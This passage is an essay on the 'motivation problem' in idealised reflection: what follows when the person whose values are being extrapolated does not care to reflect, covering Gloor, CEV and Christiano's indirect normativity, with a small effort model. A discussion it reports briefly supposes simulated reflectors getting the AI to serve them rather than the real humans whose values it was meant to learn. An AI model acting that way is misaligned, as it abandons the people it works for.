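# The motivation problem in idealised reflection: what follows if the person being extrapolated does not care about the question

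## What idealised reflection is, and where the person's willingness enters

Idealised reflection is a way of defining a person's values as whatever they would settle on after thinking under ideal conditions, with the relevant facts, as much time as they liked and expert help. Some philosophers explain value itself in these terms, and some AI researchers have proposed using this definition to tell a very capable AI what to aim at. The motivation problem arises because these conditions mostly give the person an opportunity to think, which they might not use.

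Suppose a woman, Ruth, arrives at a quiet house on a lake. She can stay as long as she likes, and the world outside stands still until she is done. A superintelligent AI adviser will answer whatever she asks about ethics, psychology or her own past. Before she leaves, she has to state what she values in enough detail that someone else could act on it, such as how much strangers matter to her compared with her family, or whether it would be good for there to be more people. Ruth understands the task and has nothing against it, but it bores her. She takes the boat out every day for a month, and on the last evening she writes half a page that says essentially what she would have written on arrival. If her values are by definition what she states at the end of her stay, then they are whatever that half page says.

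### Why anyone would define values this way

People often believe that they used to be wrong about what matters. Moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, can easily explain this by saying that the earlier belief did not fit the facts. Anti-realists deny that such facts exist, so they need another explanation. Lukas Gloor offers one in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last of nine essays on anti-realism that he summarised in *Moral Anti-Realism* (2022). On his account, people can be right or wrong about their idealised values, meaning what they would value if they were "perfectly wise and informed". Gloor says that his own past changes of mind do not seem random to him. Arguments and long-held intuitions moved him, and he expects them to do so again. Idealised values, if they exist, allow him to count such changes as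 insights, when it would otherwise be hard to say why they were better than drift.

The definition also suits people who cannot decide whether realism is true. If there is an objective morality, a perfectly informed person has as good a chance as anyone of finding it, and if there is none, the person's idealised values still pick out something that matters to them. (Joe Carlsmith's name for the stronger claim, that things are valuable relative to a person because they would value them after such a process, is idealising subjectivism.)

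Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrates the idea with an everyday example that needs no metaethics. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands over box A because Fred asked for it has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses "decision" for what Fred asks for and "volition" for what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

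In Yudkowsky's next, harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone wants to know what he would put into the code of a powerful AI. Fred would have to learn whole disciplines, not just one more fact, and answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky thinks even a crash course would take years. Different possible future Freds would probably also write different AIs.

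The difference between the two examples matters for Ruth. In the diamond case, a friend can correct Fred's choice on his behalf, since Fred lacks only a fact and nobody doubts what he would do with it. In the second case, the answer is whatever Fred would conclude after years of study and argument, so there is no answer unless he, or some imagined version of him, does that work. Most of the questions that people hope to settle by ideal reflection are of the second sort. Yudkowsky, for example, wanted a method that could reveal which of today's ordinary practices will one day look the way slavery looks now, and a person can't find that out just by learning a missing fact.

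### Environment and strategy

The phrase "perfectly wise and informed" does not specify how anyone would reach that state. Gloor specifies this with a reflection procedure, a hypothetical course of thinking whose output counts as the person's idealised values. In his account, a procedure consists of a reflection environment and a reflection strategy. The environment is the options available to the person, meaning their time, tools, information and company. The strategy is how the person would use those options.

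His own example, which he calls "My favorite thinking environment", resembles Ruth's house but has far more equipment. The setting might be a mansion on a lake or something like a Google campus. The adviser knows the various schools of philosophy and tries to be as neutral between values as it can while still following some philosophical method. It can also run experiments in virtual reality on emulations (working computer models) of the reflector's brain. A reflector could learn what they would have come to value had they read the same authors in a different order, or could have a copy of themselves live as someone of another sex or social class and report back. They could talk to simulated historical figures. If a copy has an experience it cannot put into words, the reflector may hand the whole decision over to that copy. At the end, whoever holds the authority gives the adviser a precise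 specification of values, in a format of their choosing, and this specification is the person's idealised values.

Gloor meant the environment to leave the reflector in charge as far as possible. The reflector decides what to ask, what experiments to do "(if any)", and when to stop. Ruth therefore broke no rule, since a reflector may spend a month in a boat without asking questions or doing experiments, or hand in the half page on the first morning.

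A little notation shows where the person comes in. Write *E* for the environment, *s* for the strategy and *R* for the procedure that turns the two into a statement of values. The idealised values of a person *p* are then

*V(p) = R(E, s(p, E))*.

A designer can choose every detail of *E*. The strategy *s* depends partly on *E*, because people behave differently in different surroundings, but it also depends on *p*, which the designer does not control. A more rigid environment leaves *p* less influence on the result. Gloor mentions the extreme case, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions that would sort people into types as a personality quiz does, and expects that many people would refuse to let this settle their values. Even with such a procedure, a bored person could answer at random.

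The idealisation is supposed to make Ruth perfectly wise, but it may not make her willing to reflect. Time, information and intelligence help someone who is trying to answer a question, and it is not obvious that any of them is a reason to try. They may supply one indirectly, as when a person picks up a book out of politeness and cannot put it down. Gloor makes a related point about people who do try. He thinks more time and better tools would not change what it is like to consider what to value, and many reflectors would still feel that they had to make judgement calls without any correct answer appearing. If he is right about people who are keen to reflect, the house has even less to interest someone who finds the question boring.

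Gloor classifies strategies on a scale from conservative to open-minded. A conservative reflector guards the convictions they already have, while an open-minded one learns as much as possible and puts off forming convictions. Ruth, who would rather be on the water, is hard to place on this scale because she is neither guarding convictions nor learning. The scale is meant for people who take the question seriously, and it measures how they divide their trust between their present views and their future ones.

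### Two proposals for AI

The same structure appears in two proposals about what an advanced AI should pursue, where much more is at stake. Both are forms of indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The designers write down a process that would arrive at the goal, rather than the goal itself.

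Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a process exact. He claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. A critical essay, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), reduces the construction to two steps. The designers make a mathematical model of one human brain, then specify an environment with enormous computing power where the modelled person could spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's utility function, the mathematical rule by which it ranks outcomes, is whatever that person comes up with. Nobody has to run the centuries of thought for the definition to hold. The essay compares this to defining a number as the count of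 primes below 2 to the power 2^100, which is exact even though nobody can carry out the count. The hope is that an AI could at least approximate the result.

In Gloor's terms, Christiano's environment is close to the well-equipped house, and the strategy is however the emulated person behaves. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, an early reply on the forum LessWrong, objected to this reliance on the emulated person. It proposed that researchers work out the human decision procedure from neuroscience and then idealise it by its own criteria, and complained that Christiano had formalised only how to hand that job safely to simulated people. That description is fair, whatever one thinks of the alternative. Someone in the simulation has to do the job, so what the definition produces depends on how willing they are to do it.

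*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises the difficulty of deciding whether the brain model should include hunger. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, but the capacity to go hungry is also part of what makes people feel for others. Boredom raises the same difficulty. A model of Ruth without it might work through all of moral philosophy, but we could fairly question whether the conclusions were still hers. A model accurate enough to remove that doubt would get bored and want to go rowing instead.

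Christiano's designers could avoid this problem only by choosing a different brain, such as that of a conscientious person who likes philosophy. The AI would then act on that person's values, and the choice of person would be extremely controversial, as the same essay notes.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, removes this way out because it covers everyone. Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004 at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the goal of a first superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what human beings would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further in one another's company. It would act where the extrapolated wishes of different people agree. Yudkowsky intended CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting process good enough to work out what humanity would want to replace it, and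 not as a way to produce a final constitution. If people's extrapolated wishes were against the whole scheme, the AI would rewrite itself or shut down.

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI models each person's mind and predicts where it would go, so nobody has to do the reflecting themselves. Ruth's preference for the boat still matters, because it affects what the AI has to predict. Yudkowsky describes his own moral thinking as "chipping away at the question, waiting to be struck by a good idea", and says that this chipping is what CEV is meant to extrapolate. Some people don't think about moral questions this way. "Thought faster" covers someone who would find a better plan if they spent another week on the problem, but Ruth would not choose to spend the week that way. An AI can calculate what she would conclude if she did, but it is then extrapolating a Ruth with an interest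 that she does not have, and somebody has to explain why that Ruth speaks for the real one.

The part of CEV about being the people we wished we were does bear on motivation. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Fred, who hates a man called Steve and decides to kill him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI extrapolates Fred with his hatred diminished, finds that this Fred would be horrified at the plan, and leaves the murder out of his volition. So the procedure can change what a person cares about, but it does so through a wish the person already has. If Ruth wished she took ethics more seriously, CEV could give weight to the Ruth who does. If she is content as she is, CEV has no such wish to draw on.

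Yudkowsky comes closest to discussing a real refusal in another remark about the boxes. Fred will not consider that the diamond might be in box B or discuss what should happen if he is mistaken, but he would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition here "muddled", his word for wishes that contradict themselves. This diagnosis depends on Fred's indignation. Someone who refused to think about the boxes and did not mind finding box A empty would not be muddled, and Ruth is in this position if she never comes to regret the half page.

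### Four ways of not caring

Several different people could hand in Ruth's half page, and what one should think of it depends on which of them wrote it.

Ruth as described does not care about the subject. Gloor writes that someone may survey all the defensible moral positions and feel no motivation to adopt any of them, because they have other life goals or none at all. In his earlier essay *The Life-Goals Framework*, a life goal is an objective that a person pursues for its own sake and has come to organise their life around. He also distinguishes morality as a life goal from morality as an academic interest, and a person can have either without the other. A scholar might happily spend three hundred years in the house on population ethics with no intention of living by the results. That scholar is willing to reflect but has no moral motivation. Ruth has neither the academic interest nor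 the life goal, so hers is the purest case of being uninterested.

A nurse might give up a great deal for her patients and still find moral theory unbearable. She hands in the same half page after the same month on the lake. But she wants to do right by people, so she has a reason to reflect that she would accept herself, just as someone who wants to be fit has a reason to run even if they hate running. Her obstacle is the labour, and help with it might remove that obstacle. She could ask the adviser for a summary or pass the job to a copy of herself, although a faithful copy would find the work just as unbearable.

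Other people start out keen and lose interest along the way. Gloor describes a reflector who sets up a virtual-reality experiment to learn about different kinds of pleasure and, centuries later, is still in the pleasure simulations, having forgotten the ideals that prompted the experiment. Reflectors may also lose interest because the outside world is on pause. Many people care about ethics because something urgent is going on around them, but in the house nobody is ill or poor and no deadline is approaching. The work may come to feel, as Gloor puts it, like writing the novel one always meant to write, which most people never do. These reflectors differ from Ruth because they once cared about the question, and their earlier selves, whose values are at issue, would object to what happened.

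In the remaining case, which can arise even when everybody works hard, the person who comes out of the procedure may have no interest in the original person's question. Somebody might enter the procedure wanting to know what they owe to their parents, have their intelligence enhanced several times over, and come out finding the question no more pressing than the rules of a playground game. Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to run into selves of this kind. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person, who at long distance cannot understand the wish at all. His example is a far-future self who attaches huge value to cheesecake for reasons that nobody now can follow. He suggested, provisionally, that an AI should give such selves little power to demand things and much more power to warn against them. That rule handles strange enthusiasms fairly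 well, but it helps less with indifference, because a self who has stopped caring about the question has no reason to demand or warn against anything. Philosophers who equate a person's good with what a fully informed version of them, or "ideal advisor", would want for them face the same problem.

The actual person may also not care what their idealised self would want. Yudkowsky reports people asking him, "Why care about our extrapolated volitions? Like, at all?" He replied that the extrapolation passes through the same human psychology that makes people care about love or fairness or anything else, so it already includes whatever they now treasure. This may well reassure someone who treasures those things and doubts the method, but it gives Ruth no reason to put down the oars.

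Two other kinds of people may behave like Ruth even though they care about the question. The first declines to reflect because they are already convinced. Gloor places this person at the conservative end of his scale. He thinks that the extreme is unwise for almost everyone, but he counts some grounds for settling early as good ones. A person may know the alternatives well and be unable to doubt their view, or may hold it too dear to expose it to a process that could shift it in ways they would not endorse. Such a person leaves the house on the first morning because they care so much about the question. Their half page might match Ruth's word for word, and a designer who saw only the strategy, *s* in the notation above, could not tell them apart. The convinced person is not always admirable. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a LessWrong post about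 another design for AI values, worried that many people are caught up in status games that make them want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. That is a serious difficulty for idealised reflection, but it comes from too much attachment to an answer rather than from Ruth's lack of interest in the question.

The other figure is the disinterested judge. "Disinterested" means having no personal stake in the outcome, but a good judge in a property dispute still pays close attention. Gloor's moral reflector is supposed to resemble that judge, since the moral life goals he has in mind are about what is good for others from an impartial point of view. Ruth, by contrast, has a large stake in a statement that will permanently stand as her values, but she is not interested in it.

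The motivation problem is what to say about a person's values if that person would not do the reflecting that is supposed to define them. One view restricts the procedure to people who would use it, so it gives no verdict on Ruth. A second takes her indifference at face value, as a true report of what she values. A third, with roots in older moral philosophy, holds that a fully idealised Ruth would care, and that her boredom only shows the idealisation stopped too early. A fourth treats the problem as one of engineering and proposes building the procedure so that it needs less willingness from the person in the house.

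## How lack of interest changes the result

Ruth's half page is about the least bad result an uninterested person could produce, since it at least accurately records what she valued on the day she arrived. Others who did not care about the question might hand in something false, nothing at all, or a polished document written by someone else.

### Stopping at once

If a reflector stops on the first morning, the procedure outputs the values she already had. Nothing looks wrong from the outside, because every run would give the same result, and on Gloor's account, values that come out the same on every run are well defined. But he wanted idealised values to explain how people can be mistaken about what matters, and this reflector's values are correct by definition, even if an afternoon with the adviser would have changed her mind about half of them.

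Her present values may also depend a lot on where she happened to be living. The commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* who worried about people freezing their moral views also thought that local status games play a big part in shaping those views, and a person's fundamental norms only a small one. If so, someone who stops reflecting at once keeps many of the values that her friends and colleagues were rewarding just before she left home.

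In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes a more determined version of this person, who has very little interest in the truth and, given the chance, would alter her own mind to shut off inquiry and keep some comforting falsehoods. Carlsmith asks whether we should force the full facts on her idealised self anyway, and calls this a fairly minor worry. It may be minor in her case because few people would go that far to stay ignorant, but ordinary lack of interest takes no effort and leaves a person just as ignorant.

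Ruth could also finish quickly by asking the adviser to draft a statement, skimming it and signing. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* lists subtle pressure from AI assistants among the pitfalls of reflection. Gloor suspects that complete neutrality may be impossible, and that an assistant that wrongly assumed it knew our values better than we do could lead us astray. A reflector who cares can argue with the draft, but if Ruth signs it without reading it closely, the adviser's guess is recorded as her idealised values.

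Two other pitfalls on the list also involve outside influence. Some arguments may persuade people only because they exploit the way human minds work. Gloor imagines a novel like *Atlas Shrugged* that convinces almost everyone, and a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values to keep eating it. Attackers might also simulate somebody's reflection to learn how to steer it. I would not assume that uninterested people are always more exposed to these dangers, since Ruth, on her boat, will not read the persuasive novel.

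Some reflectors stop abruptly after a long time. The huge range of options and the length of the reflection could be alienating, and Gloor thinks a reflector might break down or impulsively lock in some values "to be done with it". Someone who did this after forty years would have reached their conclusion in one evening, despite decades of notes, and the result would depend on what they happened to be reading when they lost patience.

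### Spite, guesswork and delay

A reader raised this problem almost immediately after Christiano made his proposal. In a 2012 online discussion, a commenter took up his informal example of a person with a hundred years to think. The commenter imagined kidnapping someone, putting them in a box and telling them to spend the rest of their life answering an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. The prisoner might become very resentful, and after ten years might be mentally ill and might give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulation started from a snapshot of someone's brain would feel exactly the same to the person in it.

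The question about Brad is easy, so the failure doesn't depend on how clever the reflector is or how much time they have. The reflector, who is in a box, knows the right answer but withholds it out of anger. The procedure then outputs something close to the opposite of their values, and an AI that acted on that output would leave Brad untreated.

If a bored reflector instead guesses, tossing a coin for each of twenty yes-or-no questions, she is equally likely to produce any of 2^20 statements of value, a little over a million. Gloor calls a person's values under-defined if small changes to the procedure would lead them to very different conclusions. Her values would look under-defined by this test even if she held firm views on all twenty questions and just didn't bother to consult them. Carlsmith raises a related doubt about people who are trying. Their decision at some step may depend on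 the weather or on breakfast, and he thinks it takes a lot of interpretation to treat all such choices as parts of one settled plan rather than as noise or mistakes.

Running the procedure several times and comparing the results would expose the coin-tosser, but not a reflector who was equally spiteful every time or one who always left on the first morning.

The commenter expected the obvious repairs to fail. We cannot simply cut out the parts of the brain that produce resentment and boredom. Entertainment might distract the reflector from the question or change their values. If the simulation ended as soon as they answered, they might think mostly about their approaching death, and they would have a strong reason never to answer.

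Christiano replied that the comparison was not quite right, because his reflector would have unlimited computing power. One of the first things they would do is make themselves an extremely pleasant place to work. They could also create a community to work with, made up of emulations of themselves or others, or of people reconstructed from simulated worlds like Earth.

This deals with much of the resentment, but the commenter thought it created a new problem. Someone who controls their surroundings completely could easily slip into stimulating their own pleasure instead of working. It might start innocently, with creating an attractive companion, and get worse. The commenter saw "tremendous incentives to procrastinate indefinitely". Early choices about the surroundings could also affect every later one, and designing a world from scratch might change a person's character as much as an untested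 psychedelic drug. Another participant doubted that one person could organise a society of emulations and keep everyone's values from drifting, including their own. The first commenter allowed that the result might still be good enough, and suggested running basic sanity checks on procedures like this.

Neither side had evidence about how anyone would behave in such a place, but I think the worry about delay survives Christiano's reply and even becomes more pressing because of it. A miserable reflector at least wants to get out. Suppose instead that a reflector cares quite a lot about the question, enjoys every day on the lake, and has to leave when she hands in her statement. The outside world is on pause, so nobody is worse off if she starts tomorrow, and she gets one more pleasant day and the same answer in the end. The same is true every morning after that, so she never begins, even though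 she never decides against reflecting.

In this case the procedure outputs nothing. The expression *V(p)* has no value, and an AI instructed to act on the reflector's conclusions has no conclusion to predict. Christiano discussed a version of this problem in which the reflector accidentally sets the computer running forever. A safety net could stop any program after, say, a million years, but he ultimately wanted the reflector to be able to run computations of any length, which rules out a fixed limit. A deadline for the reflector would face a similar objection. The designer would also have to choose a default answer in case time runs out, and that default would be the entire result if the reflector never started.

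Gloor's reflector who gets lost in pleasure simulations might also come back sincerely convinced that pleasure is all that matters. Carlsmith considers people who spend time in machines that produce bliss and regularly conclude that bliss is the highest good. He asks whether the machine has distorted their values or shown them something they were missing, and finds it hard to say, because idealising subjectivism has no independent truth about value to check their conclusion against. The same difficulty arises for someone who entered the simulation only because they found reflection dull.

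### Copies that will not play along

In the well-equipped house, much of the evidence comes from experiments in which copies of the reflector live other lives and report back. Gloor warns that the people in these experiments, copies included, "may not always want to play along".

He does not say what would happen next, but the result would probably suffer. Suppose the reflector sends out ten copies and only three write reports. Those three are probably the ones who enjoyed the exercise or found something that excited them, so the reflector hears nothing from the copies who came to find moral questions tiresome. The final statement would be careful and sincere, but based on a slanted sample. If all ten refused to report, the experiments would have failed and the reflector would be back to thinking alone.

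The risk is greater if the reflector hands the final decision to a copy, because the result then depends on the copy still wanting to do the job. A copy who has just lived a happy and absorbing life might see no reason to spend another decade specifying values for someone else.

Copies of a reflector are also more likely than a group of strangers to share the reflector's lack of interest. Christiano's community could consist partly of emulations of the reflector. A thousand copies of Ruth could do a thousand times as much work, but none would want to do it more than she does. Adding other people would help, but Gloor notes that the choice of company would influence the result, since people signal to one another and sympathise with the values of those they love. He expects years alone to bring loneliness and boredom, which could also affect what the reflector concludes.

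### When the outside world stops seeming to matter

Christiano himself raised the further difficulty that a reflector who found apparently infinitely powerful computers would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation. He wrote that if he discovered he was in one, his views about the moral relevance of people in hypotheticals would change.

He did not say in which direction. Another participant in the discussion expected the reflector to become more concerned about simulated people, because someone living in a thought experiment would care what happens in it, even if people in the real world need not. A decent reflector would therefore refuse to simulate whole Earths in search of colleagues, since some of those worlds would contain terrible suffering. The discussion also covered selfish values. If part of what people value is their own good, the simulated people might eventually recognise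 this and have the AI look after them instead of the biological humans whose values they were supposed to work out.

A reflector might also become apathetic, and see no point in spending another century on population ethics if none of this is really happening. The AI will act on whatever the reflector concludes, so few people have ever made a more consequential decision. That is a good reason to continue, but only for someone who still cares about the world outside. One participant compared Christiano's proposal to a trade. The AI can act on our world but cares only about the simulation's output, while the simulated people care a lot about our world but cannot touch it directly. The AI improves our world in exchange for the output it wants. This trade fails if the simulated people have lost interest in our world, because the AI then has nothing to offer them.

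The pause outside also removes a common source of moral motivation, because desperation about the world's problems would be out of place in the house. Gloor quotes Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote that people who want to change the world need a kind of desperation. It comes from realising that you would devote your life to the world's hundredth biggest problem if there were not ninety-nine bigger ones to solve first. Gloor thinks this desperation explains why some people build their identity around effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

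Gloor argues that this may change what reflectors conclude, even if it doesn't make them lazy. He expects that, without deliberate countermeasures, they will be more likely to see themselves as guardians of plans for a future utopia than as people who deal with present injustices or risks close at hand. The nurse from earlier might come out with a sophisticated view of the next million years but less concern for patients. Gloor leaves open whether such a change would be good or bad. I think it depends on whether the emergencies were what made her care. If they were, the house has removed part of what the procedure was meant to examine. If they only reminded her of something she would care about anyway, the calm of the house lets her see it more clearly.

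*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* offers some support for the view that pressure is useful. It criticises the idea that humanity should spend a long period working out its values before doing anything drastic, arguing that this could cut deliberation off from reality because necessity has often driven progress. Groups that misunderstood the world lost wars, and firms that misunderstood their customers lost business. But these examples are about whether people get the facts right when mistakes have serious consequences. Losing a war teaches an army very little about ethics, and the examples do not show that a person free of such pressure would lose interest in what is good.

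Gloor, drawing on a comment by the writer Wei Dai, describes another effect of easy conditions. People outside the reflection compete for status and resources, and much of their moral discussion is connected to that competition. Reflection without it might be purer and more careful. But competition may also stop people from adopting values that they could never motivate themselves to follow in everyday life. Without this check, a reflector could write a very demanding statement that they would not have acted on at home. Such a statement is almost the opposite of Ruth's half page, but it also fails to describe what the person cares about.

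### A small model of effort

The following model is original to this report and uses invented numbers to illustrate how interest, difficulty and time combine.

Let *w* be the weight a person gives to having a good answer, and let *c* be the cost to them of a day's reflection. With *c* = 1, a person with *w* = 100 would put up with as many as a hundred such days for a guaranteed good answer. After *e* days they have reached a considered answer with probability 1 − exp(−*ke*), where *k* measures how fast they make progress. If *k* = 0.1, that probability is 0.63 after ten days and 0.86 after twenty, so the second ten days add much less than the first ten. The person decides in advance how long to work, and chooses *e* to maximise

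*w*(1 − exp(−*ke*)) − *ce*.

One more day of work brings a gain of about *wk* exp(−*ke*) and costs *c*. The person should stop when these are equal, which gives

*e\** = ln(*wk*/*c*)/*k* if *wk* > *c*, and *e\** = 0 otherwise.

If they reflect at all, they reach a considered answer with probability 1 − *c*/(*wk*).

| Weight *w* | Progress *k* | Daily cost *c* | Days of reflection | Probability of a considered answer |
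|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 23 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 23 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 0 | any | any above 0 | 0 | 0 |

The time available does not appear in the formula and matters only if it is shorter than the time the person would choose anyway. Someone with *w* = 20 leaves after a week whether the house stays open for a month or ten thousand years. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that Christiano's proposal replaces the question of right and wrong with the question of how long to run the simulation. But the length of the simulation hardly matters for reflectors who stop well before the limit.

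Making the work easier can help a great deal. The person with *w* = 10 does not reflect at all when the daily effort is 1. If the effort falls to 0.1, they reflect for 23 days and have the same chance of a considered answer as someone who started out caring ten times as much. Some ways to make the work easier might be very simple. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* says that its author thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch, and a simulation that allowed for neither would make the work harder. A better adviser who made progress ten times faster would raise the probability of a considered answer just as much, and would also shorten the time spent in the simulation.

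A person does not reflect at all if *wk* is below the threshold *c*, where *w* is their interest in the question and their ability affects *k*. A participant in the 2012 discussion worried that Christiano's scheme needed a minimum of intelligence and that a village fool would fail. Because the model multiplies *w* by *k*, a brilliant person with very little interest can also fall below the threshold.

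At *w* = 0, improving *k* or reducing *c* has no effect as long as *c* stays above zero. If *c* were exactly zero, Ruth would not mind whether she reflected. She would choose to reflect only for pleasure, as she now goes rowing. That would require a negative *c*, and she would then continue for as long as the house stayed open.

The most important of the model's many omissions is that interest can grow or fade, whereas the model treats *w* as fixed. Suppose someone with *w* = 10 works for a week out of politeness and finds by the end that *w* has risen to 100. They will now stay for 23 days in all, though on the first morning they would have chosen to do nothing. If someone with *w* = 100 loses interest on the fifth day and falls to 10, they stop there, and the probability that they have reached a considered answer is 0.39 instead of 0.9. The burden of the work can change too, if years alone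 make it harder to bear. These possibilities matter a great deal for Ruth, because a *w* that is zero on arrival need not stay zero.

The model also assumes that people cannot tell when they have reached a considered answer. If they could, anyone above the threshold would keep reflecting until they reached one, because each day would offer the same chance of success as the day before. The threshold would not change. The model leaves out spite and procrastination.

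### What "I don't mind" could mean

Suppose Ruth's half page includes the sentence "I don't mind whether there are more people". An AI could read this as a judgment that a world with many more people is exactly as good as one without them. Anything else she mentions could then decide the matter, so even a faint preference for quiet lakes would be enough reason not to create billions of lives. If the sentence only means that she never thought about it, it doesn't support that decision, and the AI would do better to keep both possibilities open.

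Gloor's picture of moral views as mountains shows that people could write "I don't mind" for different reasons. Someone who has reflected well may see several mountains, each a complete and coherent moval view, and find that choosing between them feels arbitrary. Another person sees them just as clearly but doesn't want to adopt any of them. A third has seen only fog because they never went to look. Gloor finds it unobjectionable to leave one's values under-defined, or to be indifferent about questions on which experts disagree, provided that one clearly understands the options and their implications. Ruth's "I don't mind" does not show whether she meets that condition.

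Further questions might not reveal whether Ruth judges the two worlds equal or finds them hard to compare. We could offer her the more populous world with a small improvement, such as a better view from her house. If she judged the worlds equal, the improvement should make her prefer that one, whereas someone who found them hard to compare might still be unable to choose. But Ruth could say "fine, that one" to end the conversation, and her answer would look like a considered judgment of equality.

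We would learn more from a record of her stay. If she spent the whole month in the boat, she probably has not thought much about population ethics. But even a full record would not show for certain how much someone had thought about it. She could have turned the pages of every book in the house without taking anything in, and someone who left on the first morning could have thought about the question for years beforehand.

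How much weight "I don't mind" deserves also depends on how common lack of interest is. Suppose that, of a thousand reflectors, half are like the person in the model with *w* = 100 and half are like the person with *w* = 0. Of the 500 who care, 450 reach a considered answer. If one in five of these answers is real indifference, and everyone without a considered answer also writes "I don't mind", then 640 people write it, but only 90 of them (14 per cent) are reporting a considered judgment. If only 100 of the thousand were uninterested, the figure would be 46 per cent.

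## The view that the procedure applies only to people who would use it

One response to half pages like Ruth's is to stop treating them as idealised values. On this view, a stay in the house can show what people value only if they reflect while they are there. Ruth went boating instead, so we learn nothing new about her values from her stay. The half page may still describe her values well, but it has no more authority than a page she could have written at home.

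The strongest argument for this view compares reflection to a test that needs the subject's cooperation. In a hearing test, an audiologist plays faint tones through calibrated headphones and asks the patient to press a button at each one. If the patient daydreams and never presses the button, his chart will look like a deaf person's, but a competent audiologist will discard it without concluding anything about his hearing. Idealised reflection also works through the person's own activity, so willingness to inquire is a condition of using it, just as calibration and attention are conditions of using the hearing test.

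The comparison is imperfect because whether the patient can hear does not depend on the test, whereas idealising subjectivists think that a person's idealised attitudes make things valuable for that person. On their account, there was no hidden fact about Ruth for her month in the boat to reveal. A defender of the restriction can reply that people accepted the definition because they trust the conclusions they would reach in the house more than their present opinions. They do so because they expect argument, experience and careful thought to produce those conclusions. Without any of that, Ruth's opinions on the last evening are no better than her opinions on the first morning, and there is no reason to give them special authority.

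In the notation used earlier, *V(p)* becomes a partial function, which has a value for only some inputs, as 1/*x* has no value when *x* is 0. The lack of a value for Ruth means that this procedure cannot provide an answer about her, not that she values nothing or is indifferent.

### What Gloor's framework contributes

Gloor's essays contain most of what a defence of this restriction would need, though he does not defend it himself. In *The Life-Goals Framework*, having a life goal requires both wanting something for its own sake and adopting what he calls an "optimizing mindset", which means guarding the goal against change, caring about it in every part of life and looking for better ways to pursue it. Gloor contrasts life goals with life plans, which people pursue in a more limited way, usually to meet needs such as status or curiosity. A doctor may care a great deal about saving lives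 at her hospital and never ask whether a different career or a donation would save more. Gloor considers life goals optional and thinks adopting one does not come naturally to people.

Gloor calls a life goal a placeholder if it consists of a procedure for finding the objective. His example is to act on whatever you would conclude after thinking at length in ideal circumstances. People with such a goal have already decided to let reflection settle what they value, so the statement they would write in the house matters by their own standards. Ruth has not made that decision. Carlsmith, in a passage Gloor quotes with approval, writes that your hypothetical selves cannot tell you what to value "unless you choose to let them".

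Gloor also limits one of his own arguments to people with the right motivation. Someone who doubts that there is a single correct morality might still wager that there is one, and keep an open mind to have the best chance of finding it. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he accepts this wager for people who want to act morally but find the choice between moral outlooks arbitrary, because they lose nothing by reflecting further. He thinks the wager does not arise for someone whose interest in morality is purely academic.

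One could extend that limit to the whole procedure. If this reason to keep reflecting applies only to people with a certain motivation, perhaps the results of reflection have authority only for such people too. Gloor does not draw this conclusion, and his definition of idealised values covers everyone. He does note that people whose only life goal is to follow moral truths that nobody can express in non-moral terms might not find their idealised values personally relevant, since those values might not match the moral truths.

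The restriction is less alarming if lacking idealised values is often not a defect, as Gloor's tolerance of under-defined values suggests. Values are under-defined when the facts about a person do not narrow them down to one set. Gloor also accepts people's decisions to have no life goals, and objects only when someone would reason differently if they noticed an assumption they were making. In his example, a person believes in objective moral truth and therefore avoids firm views wherever their intellectual peers disagree. If they learned that there is probably no such truth, and that their values may stay unsettled unless they commit to something, they might start forming views of their own.

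Suppose Ruth assumes that somebody sensible will fill in whatever she leaves blank. If she would take the task more seriously on learning that nobody will, her lack of interest rests partly on a mistake, and is not the kind Gloor tolerates. If she would still be uninterested, she is closer to the people he has in mind. But he also requires them to understand the moral options, and Ruth could not do that without some of the reflection she is avoiding.

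A person can also fall outside the procedure without having under-defined values. A farmer who has never wondered about ethics may value things that any neighbour could list, such as his land, his daughters and keeping his word. Conversely, a philosopher who is eager to use the house may still leave it torn between two moralities.

### The conditions of applicability

A defender of the restriction has to specify who counts as using the procedure. The conditions below form a test that is original to this report, though Gloor's essays suggest several of them.

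1. The reflector understands the question. A widower thinks that "what do you value?" refers to his estate, and spends six careful months dividing up his furniture.

2. The reflector believes that someone will act on the answer. A retired civil servant has contributed to nine public consultations that nobody read. He assumes this is the tenth and writes something competent in an afternoon. Gloor suspects that people are more likely to form convictions on matters that they think affect what to do.

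3. The reflector cares about the question, either directly or through a wish to get things right. The nurse who hates moral theory passes because she wants to do right by her patients. A man who mainly enjoys being thought principled fails, however hard he works, because any statement that made him look good would satisfy him.

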